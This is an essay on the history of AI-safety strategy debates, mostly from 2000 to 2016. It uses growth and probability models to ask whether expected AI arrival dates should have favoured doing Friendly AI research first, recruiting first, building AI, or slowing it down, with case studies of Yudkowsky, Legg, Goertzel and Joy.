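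Something does have to change, because safety research is hopelessly behind in both cases. As long as people do one unit of safety work for every ten units of capabilities work, the amount of safety work they have finished when unfriendly AI arrives is

1,000 × 1/10 = 100 units.

In the example, safety researchers finish only 5% of the work that Friendly AI needs, whether AGI takes 37 years or 100. To finish in time, they would have to average two units of work for every one that capabilities researchers do, which is twenty times the example's ratio of one to ten. If the real ratio in 2013 was worse than that, they would have needed an even larger increase. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) put the ratio at about one to 300, and at that ratio they would have finished only about three units.

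Extra time helps if safety research is growing faster than capabilities research. As an illustration, keep Dai's 2,000 units and his starting rate of 1 unit a year, but let safety work grow at its own yearly rate *g*. After *n* years, the total is

((1 + *g*)<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) / *g*.

The table gives the time this takes to reach 2,000 units.

| Yearly growth in safety work | Years to finish | Units of work in the final year |
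|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1 |
| 5% | 95 | 98 |
| 10% | 56 | 189 |
| 20% | 33 | 342 |
| 40% | 20 | 598 |
| 60% | 15 | 720 |

To beat the 37-year deadline, the field must grow by at least about 17% a year. At 20% a year, it finishes a few years early. A 15-year deadline requires growth of about 60% a year for the whole period, while the 100-year deadline requires only about 5%. A later deadline therefore makes the task much easier, provided that the field is growing.

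The safety effort in these examples starts small but grows faster than capabilities research. At annual growth rates of 20% and 5%, it would overtake capabilities research in the nineteenth year and be about seven times larger by the end. A team that stayed small could finish before a large field only if its problem was much smaller or its people were much more productive, but Dai had assumed that the safety problem was twice as large.

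If the research includes steps that must be done in order and take 25 years in total, nobody can finish it in 15, however fast they hire. Rapid growth also brings in most of the workers very late. If an effort grows by 60% a year, about three-quarters of its work takes place in the last three years. That might suit a problem that thousands of people can divide among themselves, but it would work very badly for developing a theory in which each insight depends on the one before.

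### Growing faster than the economy

Yudkowsky replied to Dai that the ratio might indeed change. Many of the likely reasons involved the rationalist and effective altruist movements, whose members tried to reason well and to do as much good as possible. These movements supplied most of the support for Friendly AI and were growing faster than the economy.

A movement that grows by 20% a year doubles roughly every four years, so it doubles nine or ten times before a deadline 37 years away. If the economy slowed down and the movement didn't, the movement would have time to double more times. But it couldn't keep growing at this rate for long. In 100 years it would double 26 times, turning a thousand people into 67 billion. Ord expected any such movement to level off once the people easiest to reach had joined.

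Cotton-Barratt called the movement's growth the strongest single argument that economic growth might be bad, but he pointed out that a slower economy might also slow the movement. If halving economic growth cut the movement's growth by less than half, the movement would still double more times before the deadline, while a larger cut would make slower economic growth counterproductive. He guessed that the effect was less than proportional, but he wasn't very sure and didn't know how anyone could measure it.

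Prosperity might also help safety research, which brings little short-term profit and so is something of a luxury that richer societies can more easily afford. Capabilities research pays for itself sooner and would find funding even in a poorer world. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt leaned towards thinking that economic growth would usually increase safety's share, although the movement's unusually rapid growth in 2013 might make that period a special case.

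He suspected that a different picture of who would do the research lay behind all this. Yudkowsky had written that he wished he had more time to work on Friendly AI, as if the people already working on it would do a good part of the research. Cotton-Barratt expected far more people to join before AI arrived, so the speed at which their number grew mattered most. For a small group trying to finish a theory by itself, each extra year is valuable mainly as time to think.

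### Christiano's objections

Christiano, then a graduate student in theoretical computer science, thought the whole argument about growth was very unlikely to be right. He listed five things that it seemed to require:

1. How well the future goes depends mainly on whether people build Friendly or unfriendly AI.
2. This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
3. The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI's goals can stay stable.
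4. Serial depth is the main thing that makes this theory harder to develop than unfriendly AI.
5. A 1% increase in economic activity this year noticeably affects how much of the relevant AI work people do in parallel.

He didn't see how anyone could give any of these more than an even chance, and he put the probability of all five below 1%. Even if the story was true, he guessed that one year with 1% more economic activity would make the future only about 0.002% worse. Multiplying that by 1% gives an expected loss of 0.00002%. He thought growth's effect on the risk of war alone would be several orders of magnitude larger, and in the other direction.

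Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable, even the moon landing, by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. He also thought several of Christiano's probabilities were far too low. He gave odds of between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 that AI's goals would decide the long-term future, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that Friendly AI needed slow insights that unfriendly AI could do without, and at least 10 to 1 that growth affected AI research. Converting these odds to probabilities and multiplying them gives between 50% and 70%, compared with Christiano's 1%.

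He dismissed the requirement that AI should arrive soon. "80 years would not make me relax," he wrote, although that much time would certainly be good news, and he saw no obvious threshold at which it would be enough. A few months earlier he had told Shulman what a relief a median near the end of the century would be. The two remarks are not quite contradictory, since a person can be relieved to have more time and still fear that it's too little. But they make it hard to believe that he chose research because he was confident it would finish in time.

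Christiano did not think he had committed a fallacy. In his view, Yudkowsky had described one way growth could do harm, but there were many other ways AI might turn out well or badly. For example, people might need to think carefully about which of several approaches to AI was safe, and having more people to do this would help. He compared this to building a dam. It's important to understand the dam before building it, but few people would conclude that employing more engineers made a disaster more likely.

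Christiano also had a more positive argument for growth. He argued that growth speeds up most of the things people are trying to do, including education, science and better government. It doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and it probably speeds up wars and accidents by less. A faster-growing world would therefore have fought fewer wars by the time it reached any given level of technology. When Yudkowsky asked how this could help with AI, Christiano suggested that better-educated people, under less pressure from their enemies, would be more likely to delay running a dangerous system.

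Yudkowsky thought growth would only bring them to that decision sooner, with less time to develop the theory they needed to make it well. He also had less faith in their judgement, since "jaw-dropping stupidity" played a large part in the history he had read. He thought it would be fairer to ask whether people would have been better or worse prepared for AI if the world had reached the technology of 2013 by 2003.

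Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed partly because they expected different futures. Yudkowsky expected a single project to improve itself so rapidly that the rest of the world would hardly matter, which Christiano thought fairly unlikely. If AI develops more gradually and across many organisations, good institutions have more opportunities to help, and it matters less whether one group has finished a theory beforehand. They didn't settle this, but Yudkowsky and Dai both said the discussion had left them less sure that slower growth was good, which weakens the case for acting on that view.

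### Recruit first or research first?

If a small field has to become a large one, its members must decide how much of their time to spend on research. Ord thought most of them should put the research off. Someone who spent ten years on AI safety might discover that they had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that other researchers would have solved it anyway, or that later tools made it easy. He thought it quite plausible that research done immediately was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work.

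Ord based this advice partly on the median dates of 2040 and 2050 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, from which he concluded that most of the risk from AI was something like 25 to 35 years away. That was long enough to spend the next decade mainly on recruiting, training and choosing a direction, and to leave most of the specialist research until afterwards. He made exceptions for research that would attract donors, win academic respect or help people judge whether the risk was real.

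Ord used long timelines differently from the Institute. He expected decades of warning and concluded that most direct research could wait, while Yudkowsky worried that even eighty years might be too short for the theory. Which view is right depends largely on serial depth, the time needed for the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. If that chain takes five years, the field can recruit until 2024 and still finish well before 2040. If it takes 25 years, a field that waits until 2024 finishes in 2049, just before the later of Ord's two dates but nine years after the earlier one.

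## How much did the plan's chances depend on the date?

The plan's chances depended on how long the theory of Friendly AI would take as well as on when human-level AI would come. In September 2013 Muehlhauser made a rare attempt to estimate the research time. He was considering whether Friendly AI might be too hard without intelligence amplification (using drugs, genetic selection or other technology to make people more intelligent), and he doubted that it was. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out Friendly AI "in 50–150 years" if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against unfriendly AI, which he considered strictly easier to build.

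MIRI couldn't count on either condition. Yudkowsky had described such a race in June. As for the right problems, Muehlhauser thought that if able people failed within 150 years, it would probably be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill. Nobody yet knew how far training could improve those. He had sketched his views quickly and warned that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI disagreed with some of them.

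Taken literally, the estimate means a programme begun in 2013 would end between 2063 and 2163. Shulman's median of 2083 falls inside that period, and Yudkowsky's 2035 comes 28 years before it begins. Muehlhauser still didn't propose slowing AI down. His options included technical research, strategy research, better institutions and a larger movement. He did lean towards thinking slower economic growth would help. He recalled reading some economic news with glee, then remembering that under his own model it was bad news for Friendly AI.

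One reader, who thought AGI was only about a decade away if properly funded, replied that on Muehlhauser's estimate MIRI was "on the entirely wrong track". The reader wanted MIRI to examine existing designs for self-improving AI and collect imperfect protections against known dangers, much as computer security engineers do. The reader saw an early date as a reason to change the kind of research, but not to try to delay AI.

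### A programme of fixed length

A simple illustration shows how quickly the odds change with the date. It uses the combined results of Müller and Bostrom's survey, for which AI Impacts gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Suppose that the probability rises in a straight line between those years, and that a safety programme starts in 2013 and takes thirty years. The chance that AI arrives before it finishes is

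P(AI by 2043) = 50% + (3/35) × 40% ≈ 53%,

so the programme has about a 47% chance of finishing first. The last column of the table halves every waiting time, which moves the three survey dates to roughly 2017, 2026 and 2044.

| Length of programme | Year it finishes | Chance of finishing first | The same, with every wait halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 2028 | 77% | 47% |
| 30 years | 2043 | 47% | 12% |
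| 50 years | 2063 | 24% | Under 10% |
| 100 years | 2113 | Under 10% | Under 10% |

Halving the wait for AI has the same effect as doubling the length of the research programme, which is why 47% appears twice. On the halved dates, a fifteen-year programme has nearly an even chance of success, while the chance for a thirty-year programme falls by about three-quarters. The shortest programme in Muehlhauser's range was more likely than not to fail even on the survey's own dates. A planner who thought 15, 30 and 50 years equally likely would have had about a 49% chance of success on the survey's dates and between 20% and 23% on the halved dates.

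Ten extra years would raise the thirty-year programme's chance of success from 47% to 66% with the survey dates, and from 12% to 35% with the halved dates. The calculated chance is the same whether the ten years come from an earlier start, faster research or later AI. Extra time multiplies the chance by much more when AI is close, but this doesn't help planners who think they can't get any.

MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) expresses the worry that the world's elites won't take the problem seriously until AI is only a few decades away, when it will be especially hard to develop the mathematics in time. If the theory takes fifty years and the world starts on it only when AI is thirty years away, the theory will be finished twenty years too late, whether AI comes in 2045 or 2095. So a small group had a reason to start before everyone else that didn't depend on when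 AI would arrive.

The illustration leaves out several things. The survey's respondents assumed that no disaster would interrupt science, and the medians exclude most of those who answered "never", so the real chance of having more time was somewhat higher. Using a fixed length also leaves out the number of people at work, which decided the outcome in Dai's example in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* And a finished theory is useful only if the people building the first dangerous system adopt it.

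### Unfinished research

The biggest simplification is the assumption that the programme either succeeds completely or achieves nothing. A theory that is 80% complete when AI arrives might still help AI developers avoid the worst designs or recognise that a particular safeguard won't work.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from a guess that superhuman AI would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it appeared in 2022, and assumes that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take about fifty years to solve. The paper describes these figures as very uncertain. In its account, progress would slow as researchers used up the easiest ideas, but growing numbers of researchers would speed it up, as would experiments that became more relevant as AI systems came closer to the dangerous kind.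 The constant rate is a guess at how these effects combine.

With the model's starting point moved to 2013 for illustration, the risk of catastrophe is 23% if AI arrives after 27 years and 36.5% if it arrives after 13.5 years. The research reduces the risk in both cases. A fifty-year programme that was useful only once complete would have achieved nothing by either date.

The same model gives a direct argument for delay. If a year of research removes a percentage point of risk, a year's delay is worthwhile as long as other dangers add less than a point during that year. The report uses Ord's published estimates, which put the added risk at about 0.0001% a year from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural threats, and about 0.001% from nuclear war. It rates new technologies such as synthetic biology as more dangerous, though a safe superhuman AI might help people control them. It also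 notes that most earlier work tried to predict the arrival of such AI "as if it were a fixed and inevitable moment in the future". The research-first planners mostly treated the date as fixed too, because they saw no practical way to change it.

### Ord's reasons for waiting

In his 2014 article on the timing of labour, first published by the Global Priorities Project, Ord advised recruiting first and leaving most specialist research until later. He assumed that work to reduce existential risk would last for decades and that the people involved could choose what to do first.

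His main reason for postponing research was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help.

Other work is more valuable when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction saves more effort if it finds out in its second year than in its twentieth. People who learn a skill early can use it for longer. Money invested at a few per cent a year after inflation buys twice as much labour two or three decades later, and Ord thought recruiting could achieve double-digit growth for a while. He judged it quite plausible that labour spent on recruiting or on choosing a better direction was worth ten times as much if done immediately rather than later. He also guessed that research done immediately might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Taken together, these estimates imply that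 the choice of what to do first could change the value of the work by a factor of a hundred.

Those multipliers depend on the date. If an early recruit leads to others and the group grows by 15% a year, it is 66 times larger after thirty years but only four times larger after ten. Nearsightedness also matters less when AI is near, because present-day systems are a better guide to the first dangerous ones. Ord suggested that advice to newcomers might shift over the decades from building the movement, to accumulating money and influence, to specialist technical work. On the straight-line version of the survey, AI had about a 14% chance of arriving before a decade of recruiting ended in 2024, or about 39% with the waits halved.

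A reader commenting on the article questioned whether the 25 to 35 years Ord expected to have was really a long time. Another comment argues that a movement needs real research to gather around, because if you only talk about doing research, "you attract people who like to talk about research." Ord had already allowed for part of this argument by making exceptions for some early research.

Hanson, who expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, took the case for waiting much further. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017) compares AI systems with firms, governments and other organisations. Most organisations are already more powerful than most individuals, but law, competition and politics largely keep them under control. People knew so little about future AI that Hanson saw no reason not to "mostly wait and deal with any such problems later". He made an exception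 for "foom", in which one small team's AI improves within hours to months until it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. If that might happen soon, safety could depend on the system's initial design, and worrying in advance would make more sense. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought in 2019 that spending resources early required a compelling reason, since people would know more later.

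A very distant date therefore doesn't favour a research-first strategy either, unless the research takes a very long time or the final stage is very fast. Yudkowsky believed both. Someone who shared Hanson's timeline and believed neither could reasonably leave the problem to a later generation.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Ord had worked mainly from median dates. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considered the implications of uncertainty about the date. He called AI "soon" if it came within twenty years and "later" if it came in the fifty years after that. He set aside the possibility that it would take longer, because current work would then matter less.

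Almost everyone agreed that AI was much more likely to come later than soon. But researchers in 2015 were among the few who could ever help if it came soon, whereas many others would have time to work on the problem if it came later. An extra year of work usually does less good when other people have already done a lot.

Cotton-Barratt had argued in earlier posts that the expected benefit of working on a problem of unknown difficulty grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, and used this rule to make the point precise. Suppose, for illustration, that a problem might need anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range. A field that completes 100 researcher-years before AI arrives has a 25% chance of solving the problem, and one that completes 1,000 has a 50% chance. One more researcher-year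 adds about 0.11 percentage points in the smaller field and 0.011 in the larger one.

A shorter timeline can be bad news and still make immediate work more valuable. The field's overall chance of success falls from 50% to 25% because there is less time, but each researcher's contribution becomes ten times as valuable because fewer people will contribute.

Let *S* now stand for the safety problem if AI comes soon and *L* for the problem if it comes later. For each problem, *p* is the probability of facing it, *n* is how relevant present work would turn out to be, and *r* is the total amount of work it will receive. The value of extra work on *S*, compared with the same amount on *L*, is

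*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*).

This first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do. The second makes the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially and a 1% increase today leaves the total 1% higher ever after. What matters then is how much work people have already done, *h*, and the comparison becomes

*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*).

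Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at FHI.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon, relative to later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon relative to later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, later relative to soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Past work, later relative to soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

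In the first model, the medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at later AI. In the second, they give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work aimed at later AI is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two. He concluded that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value and that people preparing for later AI should concentrate on attracting more attention and work. He also concluded, more tentatively, that the field should do more to prepare for early AI.

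He was right to be hesitant about taking the numbers at face value, since the first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. The result also depends on the forecast. In the second model, preparing for early AI is the better choice if early AI is more than a third as likely as later AI. Linear interpolation between Müller and Bostrom's dates implies a ratio of at least 0.6 for someone choosing in 2015. Replacing 0.22 with 0.6 and keeping the other estimates the same gives 9 in the first model and 1.8 in the second, so both would favour preparing for early AI. The FHI researchers' median was much less favourable to early AI than the survey they had helped to publicise.

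Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people would avoid such work for social reasons. If AI has only a small chance of coming within twenty years, someone who prepares for it to come that soon will probably look foolish afterwards. A large effort might give the impression that AI is definitely close, and make it harder to get attention later if AI does not arrive by then. He favoured separate efforts for early and later AI over a single plan for both. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* describes a follow-up project to estimate the models' inputs more carefully, including the probabilities of different dates.

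The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours soon made a similar point to a wider public. Muehlhauser had by then estimated, with 70% confidence, that human-level AI was 10 to 120 years away. 80,000 Hours' *Is now the time to do something about AI?* (2016) called this much uncertainty "really worrying" because the range left a significant chance of human-level AI within twenty years.

### How the difficulty changes the answer

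Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing for early AI requires that a modest amount of work might be enough. Muehlhauser's estimate of 50 to 150 years rules that out. If the theory needs at least fifty years of successive steps, a researcher's year of work does nothing to help finish it before AI arrives in fifteen. The work helps only if AI is late, so someone who comes to expect AI earlier should value it less.

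Funders face the same problem. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated how quickly funders should spend their money, depending on when AGI arrives. They assumed that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, on which early preparation achieves little, further preparation achieves a lot, and preparation beyond that adds little. The money could go to research or to gaining influence over AI development. If safety was of medium difficulty, the best plan for the 2020s was to spend about 30% of the money each year for a median AGI date of 2030, 12% for 2040 and 10% for 2050. They estimated that funders were actually spending no more than 3% a year.

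An early date usually called for faster spending. But when success was unlikely without decades of preparation, the model's best strategy was sometimes to save money in case AI came late, even with a median date of 2030. This also required other conditions, such as a low risk of losing everything to another disaster first. Cook and Corlouer didn't find that these conditions usually held, but Muehlhauser's estimate fits well with the need for decades of preparation.

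The best date to prepare for also depends on what a person can offer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, considers AI that can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Experienced researchers who can start immediately probably do the most to prevent an AI takeover by preparing for the earliest date. Funders probably do more by preparing for a date closer to 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well, and training researchers takes years. Taylor and MacAskill call their note rough and leave aside how likely each date is. Their distinction would have mattered to MIRI in 2013, when the same small staff was trying to produce research and train new researchers.

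Even a fairly early median leaves room for some slow projects. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of three to a hundred years. Transformative AI here meant roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that was doubling the rate of scientific progress. Ord estimated that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, which leaves the book with 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The need for direct work while the field is still small can be a stronger reason than this risk to choose something faster. Ord guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

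## What did people who expected AI sooner choose to do?

Some people before 2014 thought human-level AI might be only ten or twenty years away. If the research-first strategy depended on long timelines, they should have preferred an alternative, most obviously slowing AI down. The table compares Yudkowsky in 2013 with five people who named early dates.

| Who | When | Date | Wait | What they did or urged |
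|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | 7–9 years | Build AI before anyone built worse things |
| Ben Goertzel, AI researcher | 2006 | About 2016, with enough effort | 10 years | Build AI openly and learn how to make it safe |
| Shane Legg, AI researcher | 2009 | Most likely 2025 | 16 years | Found a company to build AI, with safety work alongside |
| Anonymous commenter on LessWrong | 2013 | About 2023, with enough funding | 10 years | Develop practical safeguards |
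| Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems | 2000 | 2030, for computing power | 30 years | Give up dangerous research |
| Yudkowsky | 2013 | About 2035 | 22 years | Work out the theory of Friendly AI first |

Only Joy wanted to stop, and he had the longest wait of anyone in the table.

### A deadline of 2010

Yudkowsky was twenty when he published his first plan for AI, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. His target date was 2010, or preferably 2005, though he said this wasn't the most likely date. He chose it because he feared that nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, could wipe out humanity in a war. He thought a superhuman AI might prevent this, but only if it came before nanotechnology. In 1999 he had guessed that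 nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest, according to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 essay criticizing his forecasts.

He therefore wanted AI sooner. He planned for volunteers to develop the core of the system in public, as they had with the Linux operating system, and for companies to build an industry on it. He thought about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would keep it going for three years. He also thought his supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI, and evade the regulations if they passed. He considered moving the project to Australia or China.

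Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins that July. Until 2006 its official mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The plan soon shrank from a whole industry to one small private team. In January 2001, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers. That year the Institute's best guess was that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". So 2010 went from a deadline to a forecast within about a year, once he believed he knew how to do the work.

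The Institute began developing Flare, a programming language for the project, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. By then Yudkowsky no longer believed that a superintelligence would be good by nature. His relatives had often told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought they were wrong about people, and arguing against them made him prone to the opposite mistake about machines, as he apparently recalled in a 2004 post, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) he described realising that he had to stop and admit, "I'm not ready."

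### Legg's Halloween scenario

Shane Legg had once worked for Goertzel and written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, he gave two reasons why he thought it was risky to try to solve Friendliness before building a powerful AI. The first was that someone without a concrete design would probably miss important things. The second was that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who waited for the solution was unlikely to be first.

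Yudkowsky replied that no one could add safety to an AI as a separate module, because the whole design had to be about doing the right thing. He thought people couldn't see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals and "the ticking clock." Legg still saw the Institute as one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He thought its work was unlikely to affect humanity's future if it didn't succeed first. Another reader concluded that everyone was doomed in that case.

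For ten years, Legg had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. In December 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he turned this into a probability distribution, with a peak at 2025, an average of 2028 and 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. He expected the fastest supercomputers to perform about 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second by 2020, and thought that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. He saw the main question as whether people could find the right algorithms. Neuroscientists told him that they already had a fair idea of how the brain learns from reward. The cortex was much harder to understand, but he guessed that machine learning methods, including an early form of deep learning, could perform its function within ten years.

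Shulman, who later gave a median of 2083, objected in the comments that being 90% sure required some explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg said that the very few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI had similar estimates, but admitted that this was quite likely selection bias. When Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both fields who disagreed strongly, Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

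He had good reason to hope so. At the end of a talk in London on Halloween 2009, he had presented what he called the Halloween scenario, which Wood (2009) described in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. In this scenario, many groups would be working on AI modelled on the brain by the early 2020s. Some would get promising results and be allowed to run their programs on the largest supercomputers. Superhuman AI might then suddenly appear while there was still no practical theory of Friendly AI.

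This is close to the case that should have made people reconsider slowing AI down, because the deadline falls before the theory is ready. Wood, who had attended the talk, considered two responses but didn't discuss slowing AI down. One was to move researchers from other kinds of AI into Friendly AI, which looked very hard because they worked independently all over the world. The other was to look for reasons to think AI would take longer, which he thought reckless.

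Legg chose to build AGI. In 2009 he criticised the Singularity Institute for betting everything on one highly constrained design. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop the ones that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background until one team got close to AGI, then concentrate on making that team's system as safe as possible. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. According to TIME, their mission was to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg went on to lead the company's technical work on AGI safety. Unlike the organisation he had sketched, DeepMind was a single company with its own researchers, but it did combine capabilities and safety research. Years later, the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* still discussed whether DeepMind had sped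 up one more than the other.

Legg chose to build AI even though he thought it was dangerous. When Kruel interviewed him in 2011, he called it his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said that if this meant within about a year of human-level AI, he didn't know, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He agreed that some theoretical questions were worth studying in advance, but thought abstract analysis would be very shaky until people knew what an AGI would look like. He also worried that if companies or governments secretly panicked, they might start an arms race.

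Legg founded an AI company, while Yudkowsky wanted the theory of Friendly AI first. A disagreement from 2008 explains their choices much better than their timelines do. They had disagreed about whether anyone could work out how to make an AI safe before knowing how it would work. Their timelines were only seven years apart, since Legg gave Kruel 2028 as his 50% date and Yudkowsky's median was 2035. If Friendly AI needed the 50 to 150 years that Muehlhauser guessed, both dates were far too early for the theory to be ready.

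### Learning from early systems

Goertzel's forecasts depended on how much effort people made. In a 2006 talk he argued that people could reach a good singularity in ten years if they really tried, and on his blog he described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress. Respondents to a survey he later helped run at the AGI-09 conference thought money mattered much less.

Ben Goertzel was an adviser to the Singularity Institute, but he rejected its central worry. After people influenced by the Institute criticised a post about his own AI project, he set out his objections in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "scary idea" was that anyone who built advanced AI without first proving it safe would very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel thought people should build early systems, experiment on them and develop a theory of safety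 from the results. Karnofsky later wished for something similar, a laboratory where researchers could experiment on their AI, but unlike Goertzel, who was trying to build it, he was prepared to wait.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) gave up on guaranteeing that AI would be friendly and looked for ways to improve the odds, such as teaching an AI ethics as it develops and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow. They also recommended developing advanced AI sooner rather than later, which was terrible advice from MIRI's perspective because it thought it was already short of time.

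The anonymous commenter told Muehlhauser in September 2013 that MIRI was on "the entirely wrong track", and argued more directly from how soon AI would arrive. The commenter expected it in about a decade and thought that even finding out whether a provably friendly AI was possible would probably take too long. The commenter refused to give MIRI money for this reason. MIRI was then working on the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty in getting an AI to trust a successor that reasons the same way it does, and the commenter called this work a "near complete waste of time".

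The commenter suggested an AI whose only goal would be to make a chosen group of people more intelligent, all at about the same pace. The design would penalise any plan in which the AI became smarter than those people, even briefly. It would give little weight to the distant future, so that the AI left long-range decisions to the people it had improved. The commenter expected hundreds of other problems to need similar fixes.

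Another reader objected that making people far more intelligent without changing what they want seems to require a technical account of what they want, which is a large part of the Friendly AI problem. If so, the safeguard needed much of the theory it was meant to replace, and a ten-year deadline would not make that theory any easier to develop.

People could also prefer imperfect safeguards without expecting AI within a decade. Fox and Sotala had argued for them in January 2013 because they thought Goertzel's OpenCog and similar projects would probably finish before the Institute did. Their argument depended on who would finish first, and that could be the same whether AI arrived in 2025 or 2075.

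### Giving up the research

In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make people an endangered species. He wanted a much broader public discussion and raised the possibility that scientists might voluntarily give up research in these areas (Dixon, 2000, *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems*).

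Joy based the date of 2030 on Moore's law, which he expected to hold until at least then, according to CreativePro's *Notes from the Epicenter*. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, it would grow about a millionfold in thirty years, and he thought that would be enough for intelligent robots. Like Moravec's, his forecast was about hardware alone. Joy was also worried about two other technologies, so we can infer little from his proposal about what he would have done if AI had been the only danger.

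Joy and Yudkowsky both feared nanotechnology in 2000, but they drew opposite conclusions because they disagreed about whether restraint could work. Joy took the lesson from the nuclear scientists of the 1940s that researchers must accept personal responsibility before events move too fast. Yudkowsky expected the danger much sooner and had less faith in restraint. He wrote that nobody could count on delaying until 2020, and he planned to win the race by building AI first.

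Restraint came up again on LessWrong in 2012, after two investors put $15 million into an AI company called Vicarious. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* asked what people should do if this set off a wave of similar projects worth $450 million over ten years. A third of that money, if spent on basic capabilities research, would pay for about 1,500 person-years of work. One suggestion was to persuade programmers to refuse jobs on unsafe AGI projects, since people with the necessary skills could easily find other work. Someone else warned that any attempt to hinder research by people connected with LessWrong or the Singularity Institute would be "a catastrophe for this community", and predicted that they would be called cranks at best and that the FBI would get involved at worst.

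Imagining a short timeline led some people to think about slowing AI down. The objection was that a small group with little standing could badly damage itself by trying, which would have been at least as true with AI ten years away as with fifty.

### Did the date or the work come first?

Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Legg all tried to build AI. People who build AI tend to expect it early, whether because optimists take up the work or because the work makes people optimistic. Either effect would produce a correlation between expecting AI early and trying to build it, even if nobody chose to build AI because they expected it early.

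Yudkowsky's early forecast fits this explanation well. He had a plan for building AI before he predicted that it would succeed by about 2010. Legg's case is less clear. He had been predicting 2025 for a decade before he helped found DeepMind, so the company can't have made him optimistic, though working in the field could have. And people didn't need to expect AGI soon to work on it, since the median date in the AGI-09 survey was 2040.

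The cases also overlap. Goertzel had employed Legg and advised the Singularity Institute, and the 2013 commenter recommended two of Goertzel's ideas, a design for self-improving AI called GOLEM and an "AGI nanny" that would watch over other development. So four of the five, all except Joy, had links to one small circle that favoured building AI. Someone who expected AI soon and wanted to stop it had little reason to join that circle or post on LessWrong, and would be much harder to find now unless, like Joy, they had published in a magazine such as *Wired*.

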